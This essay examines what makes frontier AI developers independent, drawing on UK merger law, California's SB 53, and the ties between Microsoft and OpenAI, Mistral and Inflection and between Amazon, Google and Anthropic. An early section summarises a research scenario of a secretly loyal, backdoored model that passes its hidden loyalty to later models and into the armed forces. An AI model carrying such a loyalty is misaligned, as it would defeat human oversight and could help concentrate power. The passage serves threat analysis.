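# When two frontier AI developers count as independent

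## Why developers are counted, and what independence can mean

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both frontier developers, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Anyone counting frontier developers has to decide whether to count Google and Anthropic as two, one, or something in between. The same problem arises across the industry, because rivals hold shares in one another and rent one another's computers, several share investors, some train their models on a competitor's outputs, and all answer to a government.

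Two companies can be separate in one respect and joined in another, so whether they count as independent depends on the reason for counting. A competition regulator wants to know whether customers have a real choice. Much of the recent writing on the number of AI developers comes instead from a fear that arrangements made during the rise of advanced AI will become impossible to undo.

### Why the number matters

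*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, states this fear bluntly. It says that just five companies control the general-purpose models through which people increasingly interact with the world, and that this concentration of power will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". Few organisations can pay for the compute (the specialised chips and data centres) that frontier training needs, and those that can pull further ahead. This cost explains why the industry is concentrated but doesn't show that the concentration is permanent, since leading companies in other expensive industries have lost their positions before.

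*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a possible mechanism for permanence. Even a dictator today relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. If AI systems that obey one person replaced them, that check would disappear. The head of a leading developer could secretly train a model to serve him or her. If that model then helped to build its successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually into the armed forces. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a separate Forethought essay on the long-run future, looks for effects that depend on the path history takes and are about as persistent as extinction. A regime whose army cannot desert is at least a candidate, though the case for this scenario rests on argument rather than on any observed example.

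Having several separate developers would make it harder for a president or chief executive to obtain an AI system that obeys them alone. If one developer refuses to build it, another may agree, but the one that refused remains outside the scheme, with the skill to work out what is going on and a commercial reason to expose it. Davidson and Hadshar make this point in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project*, arguing that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) project would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise or incentive to reveal malpractice.

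A government can also drop a developer it is unhappy with if it buys from several, but not if that developer is its sole supplier. Davidson and Hadshar add that a lone project would have much less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, since no competitor would be taking its customers.

Another reason to count developers is to guard against error or sabotage. Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from "multiple independent AI projects", so that a secret loyalty planted in one project's systems does not end up in all of the military's AI. It also suggests that projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor each other. Two suppliers whose models had inherited the same hidden flaw would meet the wording of the recommendation but give the army no protection against that flaw.

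Not everyone thinks that more developers are better. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a race among companies that want, or claim to want, to slow down but can't because the others would overtake them. A single international project could set its own pace, though the same paper concedes that it might become very powerful relative to any one of its member states. Davidson and Hadshar accept that merging the Western projects would probably reduce racing among them, but they doubt that the gain would be large, because regulation can restrain a race between companies and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. Merging might also provoke China to speed up. Their tentative best guess is that a merger would do net harm because it would concentrate power.

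The two camps disagree about whether it is good for developers to be separate, but both need to know how separate they are. Both are largely concerned with the same property, because the freedom that lets a developer refuse a bad order also lets it refuse a pause.

### Three senses of independence

Independence is the degree to which one developer can decide, survive and fail separately from another. Each part has its own test:

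- Separate decisions: can A act against B's wishes?
- Separate survival: can A continue if B withdraws?
- Separate failure: do A and B go wrong together? (Here the independent answer is no.)

Under the tests for decisions and survival, one developer can depend on another without the reverse being true. A small lab may be unable to survive without the company it rents from, while that company would be barely affected by losing the lab. The test for failure is the same in both directions, because it concerns whether the two developers go wrong together.

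Two invented labs, Alder and Birch, show how developers can be independent in one of the three senses but not in another. Birch trains its models in data centres it rents from Alder, on a ten-year contract that gives Alder no say in Birch's business and no right to cancel. Birch makes its own decisions, and Alder can't stop it from releasing a model that Alder strongly prefers it to withhold. But Birch depends on Alder to survive, because if Alder goes bankrupt and the data centres shut down, Birch stops operating too.

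Now suppose Birch has its own data centres, its own customers and a few years' cash, but Alder buys 60 per cent of its votes. Birch could carry on if Alder disappeared, but as long as Alder exists, it can stop Birch from releasing anything.

Finally, Alder and Birch could be connected even if they had no shares, contract or other dealings between them. This would happen if both trained their models on the outputs of the same third model, and that model had a blind spot for one kind of security hole. Each lab makes its own decisions and would survive if the other failed, and no document the two companies signed would reveal the connection. But their models miss the same hole, so an attacker who gets past one gets past both.

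In practice, the senses of independence overlap. If the rental contract has a cancellation clause, Alder can threaten to take back the machines unless Birch drops a product. Birch's dependence on Alder for its survival then gives Alder influence over Birch's decisions. How much influence depends on whether Birch could find machines elsewhere and whether Alder could afford to lose the rent.

### Three levels of control

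Most official findings about ties between AI companies concern decisions and use the vocabulary of UK merger law, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains in its guidance on merger jurisdiction and procedure. One condition for reviewing a deal is that two businesses "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. Control has three levels.

Material influence, the lowest level of control, is the ability to affect a company's policy without being able to decide it. Policy includes strategy, budgets, senior appointments and major investments. The CMA need not show that anyone has used the influence. A shareholder with more than 25 per cent of the votes usually has material influence, because in a UK company that is generally enough to block a special resolution, the kind of shareholder vote that large decisions often require. Below 25 per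 cent, the CMA looks for other factors, such as board seats, and it has rarely found material influence in a holding of less than 15 per cent.

A contract can also contribute to material influence. Suppose a company buys most of an important input from one supplier and cannot readily get it from anyone else. If the supplier could threaten to stop supplying it unless the company adopts a particular policy, the supplier may have material influence even if it owns little or none of the company. Alder's cancellation clause is an example.

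De facto control is the ability to decide a company's policy without a majority of the votes. A shareholder with 40 per cent might have it if so few others vote that 40 per cent is enough to win at every meeting. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes on the CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, describes it as the ability to determine policy unilaterally. The CMA acknowledges that there is no clear line between de facto control and a strong case of material influence.

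Legal control, which the CMA also calls a controlling interest, generally means more than half of the votes. An investor may create a new merger each time it moves up a level of control, so the CMA could in principle review the same two companies three times. Losing some control does not in itself create a new merger.

A company under another's legal or de facto control fails the test of separate decisions. A company under material influence is harder to classify. It can still go against the other party's wishes on many matters, though it may face consequences for doing so, and perhaps it can't on matters the other party can block. A finding of material influence gives the CMA a ground for reviewing a deal, but it does not establish that two companies act as one. Material influence also doesn't sort companies into separate groups, because one shareholder may own a majority of a company while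 another has material influence over it. A lab could also be under the material influence of two rivals at once, and it would then be unclear which of them to group it with.

Under this scheme, a company's dependence on another for survival matters only if it affects the company's decisions. Citing a 2013 judgment, the CMA accepts that economic dependence is not enough by itself and must allow one party to influence the other's strategic choices. Birch, with its uncancellable lease, would probably not be under any level of control by Alder, even though Alder's bankruptcy would put it out of business. Merger law does not cover shared failure between companies that have no dealings with each other.

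The scheme may change. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* describes a government consultation that covered merger control. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026) reports that ministers then included a Competition Reform Bill in the May 2026 King's Speech.

### The affiliate rule in California

California groups companies differently, and for a different purpose. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person" (reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53*, 2025). The control may be direct or through intermediaries, and "person" includes companies.

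The definition matters for a revenue threshold. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Large ones must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarize for the state the risks they find in their internal use of the models.

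Suppose Birch earns $50 million a year and Alder earns $10 billion. Birch is a large frontier developer if Alder holds 60 per cent of its votes, because Alder's revenue then counts towards the threshold, but not if Alder owns only a fifth of Birch in non-voting shares and has no other hold over it. Cases between these are harder because the act's definitions don't include "control", so it is unclear whether de facto control or influence through a contract for compute would be enough.

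Even where the rule applies, it combines revenue without changing the number of developers. If Alder and Birch each train a frontier model, they are two frontier developers under California's law, with one combined revenue. That makes sense for a law meant to stop a rich group from sheltering behind a small subsidiary. But it would be a misleading guide to how many separate decision-makers exist, because it would count a parent and the subsidiary it controls as two.

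### What "frontier" means

All of this assumes a list of developers, and that list depends on which models count as frontier. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to.

Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate its compute before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training, when it may be too late to take precautions, so governments use compute as a stand-in for capability and risk. Belfield expected the thresholds to rise over time and catch only a small number of systems, and thought that international governance could concentrate on five to ten companies.

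As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites a projection of around 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, so that "frontier developer" continues to mean a developer actually at the frontier. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to make.

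The alternative is to measure closeness to the best model. Forethought used the strictest form of this measure when it observed that, as of April 2025, only three developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. A different test might produce a different list, and a looser rule, such as counting any lab within six months of the leader, would include more developers.

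The effect on the count is large. Forethought described all the frontier developers of early 2025 as based in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains using data from the research group Epoch AI, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Both can be right, because a list of record-holders is much shorter than a list of advanced models. But anyone who starts from the list of record-holders will never have to ask whether two Chinese labs are independent of each other, or of the Chinese state.

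## Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection

Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA ruled on Microsoft's dealings with three AI labs and reached a different conclusion about each. It found that Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral, a French lab. It found that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but not de facto control. And it found that Microsoft had taken over part of Inflection, a chatbot startup, without buying the company. The CMA applied the same law to the same investor in all three cases, so the different conclusions reflect differences in Microsoft's ties to the labs.

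### Money, machines and a licence

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. By then, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and was OpenAI's largest investor, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

Microsoft's investment gave it little say in how OpenAI was run. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the non-profit. They could vote only on the matters that investors usually insist on to protect their money. The non-profit ran the company through a managing entity it wholly owned. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right.

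The commercial contracts gave Microsoft much more. They made it OpenAI's only supplier of compute for research, products and the API (the application programming interface, through which other companies build software on OpenAI's models). OpenAI had to buy a series of supercomputers from Microsoft and host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, so only the two companies could exploit it. The licence excluded anything relating to artificial general intelligence, over which OpenAI kept sole rights. Each company paid the other a share of what it earned from the technology.

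OpenAI still chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. Under the 2019 agreements, only Microsoft could commercialise technology from the partnership, but from 2021 OpenAI could too. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

In early 2023, OpenAI's supply contract left it unable to train or sell a model without Microsoft's machines, even though Microsoft's voting rights alone made it look like a passive investor.

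### Altman's dismissal and return

In early November 2023 the non-profit's board had six members. Three were senior figures at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, came from outside the company.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman as directors. Microsoft was told less than an hour before the news became public. On the evening of 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a public petition threatening to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and then stepped down. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire anyone who wanted to come. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return,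 that Toner and McCauley would leave the board, and that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join it.

These five days are evidence both for and against OpenAI's independence. The board dismissed its chief executive without consulting its largest investor, which the board of a controlled company could hardly have done. But it couldn't uphold the dismissal once Microsoft had offered to hire the staff. Few employers could have made that offer credibly. Microsoft already owned the computers that ran OpenAI's models and held a licence to the technology, so the staff could presumably have continued much of their work there.

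On 8 December 2023, the CMA invited comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or changes to it, had created a merger (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). It made its decision on 5 March 2025.

In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the board of OpenAI's non-profit, a right it had given up by July 2024. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia.

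The largest change came on 21 January 2025, when Microsoft announced that it was giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It would instead have a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the order first but could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft didn't supply. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This made possible Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in American data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure.

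### What the CMA made of the three ties

Microsoft admitted during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The open question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither kind of power over it. By September 2024, it was describing Microsoft's potential levers over five critical inputs and giving examples of their use. OpenAI was also planning a restructuring by then, and argued that Microsoft had an incentive to exploit the plan to gain more influence. OpenAI therefore gave the later evidence in the middle of a negotiation, though the CMA could check it against internal documents from both sides.

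The CMA found that Microsoft's investment and role in governance gave it more influence over OpenAI than its formal rights suggested. Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers and had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. But that influence had limits. Microsoft no longer had an observer on the non-profit's board, which had grown from four members in December 2023 to ten in January 2025, most of them independent. New investors and a credit line from a group of banks had also made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's money.

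The CMA also considered Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, and judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had nothing to do with the dismissal, and its executives had very little direct contact with the board afterwards. OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition for Altman's return. Altman told Microsoft who had been proposed for the new board, but Microsoft's view was not decisive.

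The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned to OpenAI without Microsoft's active support. That support may have been necessary for his return, but it was not sufficient, and de facto control requires something closer to sufficiency. Microsoft still had considerable power over a rival in a crisis, which a list of voting rights would not have shown.

Compute was Microsoft's strongest source of influence over OpenAI, whose demand was growing fast and which had no other supplier. An exclusive supplier does not need a veto over a lab's plans, because a lab that can't get machines can't train models or serve users. According to the CMA, the arrangement gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies that used other clouds had already suffered. The CMA thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree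 of influence even after the January 2025 changes.

On intellectual property, the CMA looked at Microsoft's licence and at contract terms that restricted what OpenAI could do commercially. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, although the software company seems to have built its product using OpenAI's API. OpenAI's deal with Apple went ahead, and Microsoft appears to have been content with it.

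Microsoft pointed to cases where OpenAI had clearly acted independently. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's own business customers, and in May 2024 it announced features that connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft had an obvious interest in making this argument, but a company that controlled OpenAI would probably have stopped at least ChatGPT Enterprise.

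The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It redacted most details of how Microsoft applied pressure, citing commercial confidentiality, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but can't check how close Microsoft came to de facto control.

### How much depended on compute

In the summary of its decision, the CMA said it had considered all the evidence, "particularly" the recent developments that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. It was more guarded in the detailed assessment, where it noted that the new terms had important limitations and said only that they "may" weaken Microsoft's ability to apply pressure.

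These passages are consistent if the loosening of terms in January 2025 was just enough to keep Microsoft below the threshold for de facto control. The CMA never said what it would have decided under the old terms. It limited its finding to the partnership "in its current form", which was then six weeks old. In early 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's sole supplier of compute and its largest investor, and a few months earlier it had helped to bring back the chief executive. A finding of de facto control would have been much more plausible then.

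The length of the inquiry therefore mattered. Macfarlanes put it at 15 months, which gave the companies time to renegotiate the terms under examination. They had commercial reasons to do so, since OpenAI needed more compute. Nothing in the decision suggests that they changed the terms to satisfy the regulator, though the effect on the outcome would have been the same if they had.

Some critics argued that government pressure on regulators to favour economic growth may have guided the result, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The decision came one day after the formal launch of the inquiry, but that is weak evidence of pressure because the CMA had been collecting submissions and documents since December 2023. The broader suspicion is harder to test from outside because much of the evidence is confidential.

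### Why no jurisdiction does not mean independence

The CMA closed the case because it had no jurisdiction. Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, but the CMA did not think the investment worth investigating at the time, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note on the new agreements, and the CMA decided that they had not changed Microsoft's level of control. By the time of the inquiry, it was too late to review the 2019 investment, since the CMA generally has four months from the date when a merger takes place or becomes public. The CMA would have had a new merger to review only if Microsoft had moved to a higher level of control.

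Microsoft's admission that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 worked in its favour, because the longer the influence had lasted, the less there was for the regulator to examine.

In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), decided six months before it closed the OpenAI case, the CMA treated Microsoft and OpenAI as having ceased to be distinct, on the ground that the 2019 investment had given Microsoft material influence. It therefore included ChatGPT among Microsoft's products when it measured competition. The CMA could review the Inflection deal only if the deal passed a size test, which it did because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25 per cent of UK visits to chatbot websites. Without ChatGPT's traffic, they might well have fallen short.

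The two decisions are consistent because they apply different tests. Material influence is enough for a regulator to count two companies together when it calculates market share, but a new merger requires an increase in control. The March 2025 decision therefore does not show that OpenAI is independent of Microsoft, which had held material influence over it, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, for more than five years. The CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said that its lack of jurisdiction was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

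### The terms since 2025

The contracts the CMA examined did not last long. OpenAI (2025) announced a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025 that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. This left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. The percentage is on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which counts the shares that would exist if every investor, employee and other owner converted their holdings into ordinary shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the figure would have been 32.5 per cent. Microsoft's stake is above the UK's usual 25 per cent threshold for material influence, but that threshold refers to votes, and a stake in a company's value need not carry an equal percentage of its votes.

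A second renegotiation followed six months later, when Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. The main terms have changed as follows:

| | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for OpenAI | Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal | Microsoft is the "primary" cloud partner |
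| Sale of OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue share | Each pays the other | Each pays the other | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft to 2030, up to a cap |

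In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft announced no change to that commitment in April 2026. Quartz (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNBC, reported that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue and that the rate stayed the same when the companies agreed the cap.

The AGI clause has lost most of its force. Under the terms the CMA examined, OpenAI had sole rights to technology relating to AGI, so reaching AGI would have shut Microsoft out of the most valuable systems. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI also extended Microsoft's rights to models built after that point, though exclusivity and the revenue share still depended on the panel's decision. Since April 2026 the revenue share has continued regardless of OpenAI's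 technical progress, and the exclusivity has ended. OpenAI might once have weakened Microsoft's position by declaring AGI, but it now has to wait for the remaining terms to expire on fixed dates.

In return, OpenAI gained the right to develop some products jointly with other companies and to release the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of models that meet certain capability criteria. If the CMA repeated its analysis today, it would probably find less influence through compute and intellectual property than it did in March 2025. Its finding on governance is harder to predict because it would depend on the voting rights attached to Microsoft's shares.

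The October 2025 agreement also allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Until AGI arrives, the agreement limits the computing power Microsoft can use for this work if it draws on OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) reported that Microsoft was building its own frontier models. Microsoft could therefore become a frontier developer while owning about a quarter of OpenAI and holding a licence to use its technology until 2032. Whether the two companies' models would fail together depends on how much of that technology Microsoft has used.

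### Which side now depends on the other

In 2023 OpenAI was clearly not independent of Microsoft, since it could not have trained a model without Microsoft. The sums that OpenAI now pays make its independence harder to judge.

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026, according to its annual filing (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, so Microsoft is its creditor as well as its shareholder, supplier, licensee and competitor. Microsoft recorded another $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the next quarter. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, calculated that this was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices.

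Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI looks heavier within its AI business. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of company filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 per cent. The figure depends on what counts as AI revenue, but even half that share would be a lot to receive from one customer.

Microsoft would nevertheless survive the loss of OpenAI. It made $165.9 billion before tax in the year to June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026). If OpenAI had paid nothing that year and Microsoft had still borne every cost of serving it, that profit would have fallen by about a seventh. At the latest rate of $10 billion every three months, it would have fallen by nearly a quarter. Microsoft might also have to write off a stake worth more than $100 billion and find other customers for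 its data centres. The net value of its property and equipment, much of it servers, rose from $205 billion to $313 billion in the year. As long as compute stays scarce, Microsoft could probably resell the capacity, though perhaps at a lower price.

OpenAI would have a harder time. It may now use any cloud provider, but that helps only if another provider has capacity to sell, and replacing capacity on this scale would take time. Its $250 billion purchase commitment also ties it to Microsoft for years. Even if all of the latest quarter's $10 billion had been for Azure services, which it was not, the commitment would take more than six years to fulfill at that rate.

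On the test of survival, OpenAI still depends more on Microsoft than Microsoft does on OpenAI, but the gap has narrowed, which affects decisions as well as survival. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, a landlord's threat to take back its machines was only as credible as its ability to do without the rent. Microsoft could do without OpenAI's payments, but its shareholders would notice the loss, so any executive thinking of using compute to pressure OpenAI now has to consider the next quarterly results.

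Accountants and regulators focus less on whether two developers' systems could fail in the same way. The CMA noted in 2024 that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products. A bank that bought one AI system from OpenAI and another from Microsoft as a backup might therefore get the same model in both. The two systems would then share the model's flaws, even if the companies were commercially independent. Microsoft's own models could serve as a backup if the bank asked for them and they didn't have the same flaws.

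### Mistral

Mistral, founded less than a year earlier, announced its partnership with Microsoft in February 2024. The deal shared several elements with Microsoft's OpenAI deal. Microsoft supplied money and compute, sold Mistral's models through Azure, and discussed joint research. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) found that none of this amounted to material influence.

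Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral through convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares when the company next raises money. Once converted, the bonds would have given Microsoft less than 1 per cent of Mistral, with no board seat and no special veto. Other investors bought bonds in the same €120 million issue, and Nvidia bought more than Microsoft. Azure supplied a "relatively modest" part of the compute Mistral had under contract, and other cloud providers supplied the rest. Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and Snowflake. Joint research between Microsoft and Mistral was only a possibility.

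The CMA asked whether a compute agreement made the lab so dependent on its supplier that the supplier could materially influence the lab's commercial policy. It considered whether the agreement locked the lab in through exclusivity or limited its commercial freedom, for example by requiring the supplier's consent. Mistral's agreement did neither. Mistral could have refused an unwelcome demand from Microsoft and bought more compute from another supplier.

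Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, objected that the test is so vague and broad that it casts suspicion on almost any investment. He has a point, because the CMA didn't say what proportion of a lab's compute makes it dependent, and it spent time on a case that gave very little reason for concern. But the test does separate the two cases it was built on, since Mistral had several suppliers and OpenAI had one. A lab with two large suppliers that were also large shareholders would be much harder to classify.

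### Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company designed its chatbot, Pi, to be a friendly companion as well as a source of answers. Inflection trained its own models and built what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters with the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. The CMA found that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competitors, although few people used it.

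On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several of Inflection's employees. It had in fact hired almost the whole team, including Suleyman and Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and extended its line of credit. It agreed to lend some of the engineers back to Inflection temporarily, because their replacements needed help to keep things running.

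Microsoft argued that this was not a merger. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and the deal did not depend on a minimum number of acceptances. Inflection kept its products and its intellectual property and could license them to anyone. In Microsoft's view, it had merely hired people on the open market and taken a licence so that Inflection wouldn't sue them for using what they knew.

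The CMA disagreed. Under UK law, an "enterprise" is a set of business activities, regardless of which legal entity carries them out. The courts distinguish between taking over such activities and acquiring "bare assets", such as equipment or individual workers, that a company could have collected separately. If Microsoft had recruited the same number of engineers one by one from different employers, it would not have gained a team with established projects, shared know-how and a way of working together. The CMA also found that the team continued at least Inflection's consumer work at Microsoft.

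The CMA thought that hiring the team might have been enough to count as a merger, even without the licence. AI models go out of date quickly unless people keep improving them, so the intellectual property that Inflection kept would soon lose its value without the staff who understood it. The same reasoning applies to counting independent developers, because a lab's ability to train a frontier model lies largely in a few dozen or a few hundred people, who can leave within a week.

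Inflection continued as a company under a new chief executive and shifted its focus to business customers. It kept Pi open, though in August 2024 it announced a limit on free users' messages to reduce the strain on its chips. Microsoft told the CMA that this showed Inflection still controlled Pi's future. Microsoft may have been right, and on the test of separate decisions, Inflection may even have been freer of Microsoft in late 2024 than OpenAI was. But Inflection no longer had the team that had built its models, and it had stopped being a frontier developer on any reasonable definition. It had never met the strictest definition, which includes only labs that have held a record.

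The CMA found that it could review the deal and cleared it in September 2024. Pi had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had failed to win and keep more users, and rivals did not see it as much of a threat, so customers lost little. But a capable team now answered to Microsoft, which was a loss for anyone who wants many separate organisations to be able to build advanced AI so that one can refuse what another accepts.

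## Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA's Microsoft decisions did not settle the hard case of Anthropic. OpenAI had one supplier of compute, which gave Microsoft strong influence over it, while Mistral could turn to several. Anthropic also has several suppliers but depends heavily on each. Amazon and Google rent it machines, sell its models to their own customers, compete with it, and together own more than a quarter of it.

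Anthropic's ties are easier to study than OpenAI's because it had to publish its main contracts before listing on the stock market. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the listing, which was completed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the missing details include chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's money and the capacity targets attached to Amazon's.

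### Shares without votes

When trading began on 19 November, Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google held 13.4 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took these figures from the final prospectus. At the offer price, Amazon's holding was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Google had bought roughly $10 billion of its Anthropic shares in a $26 billion sale that accompanied the listing and was mostly to Anthropic's suppliers.

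Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all Class N shares, which earn the same profits as ordinary shares but carry no vote except where the law requires one. If either company sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become ordinary shares, which the buyer can vote.

Amazon made part of its investment through convertible notes, and its stake would rise from 14.6 to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all into shares. The notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 per cent, and Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing. Its 14.6 per cent stake is already above 12, so the cap probably uses a wider share count that includes options and other shares not yet issued. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation uses a wider count of this kind, and Amazon's $161 billion is less than 11 per cent of that valuation.

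Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Google has a similar cap of 14.99 per cent, which it can also waive. The caps therefore don't protect Anthropic from an investor that wants a bigger share, but the investors' lack of votes is a firmer limit.

### Who elects the board

Voting rights would give Amazon and Google little influence anyway. Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company, the Founder LLC, that holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The share earns no profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Holders of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9 per cent, so the founders can outvote them even if they all vote together.

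However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders' share normally decides the remaining seats. The Trust and the founders' company can therefore elect every director between them, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, though the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

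In October 2026, the Trust had four members and one empty seat. The members were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Days before Anthropic's first public filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the Trust opaque because Anthropic had not disclosed the rules governing it. The filing included the trust agreement.

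Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The founders' special share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Neither change would give a supplier any votes.

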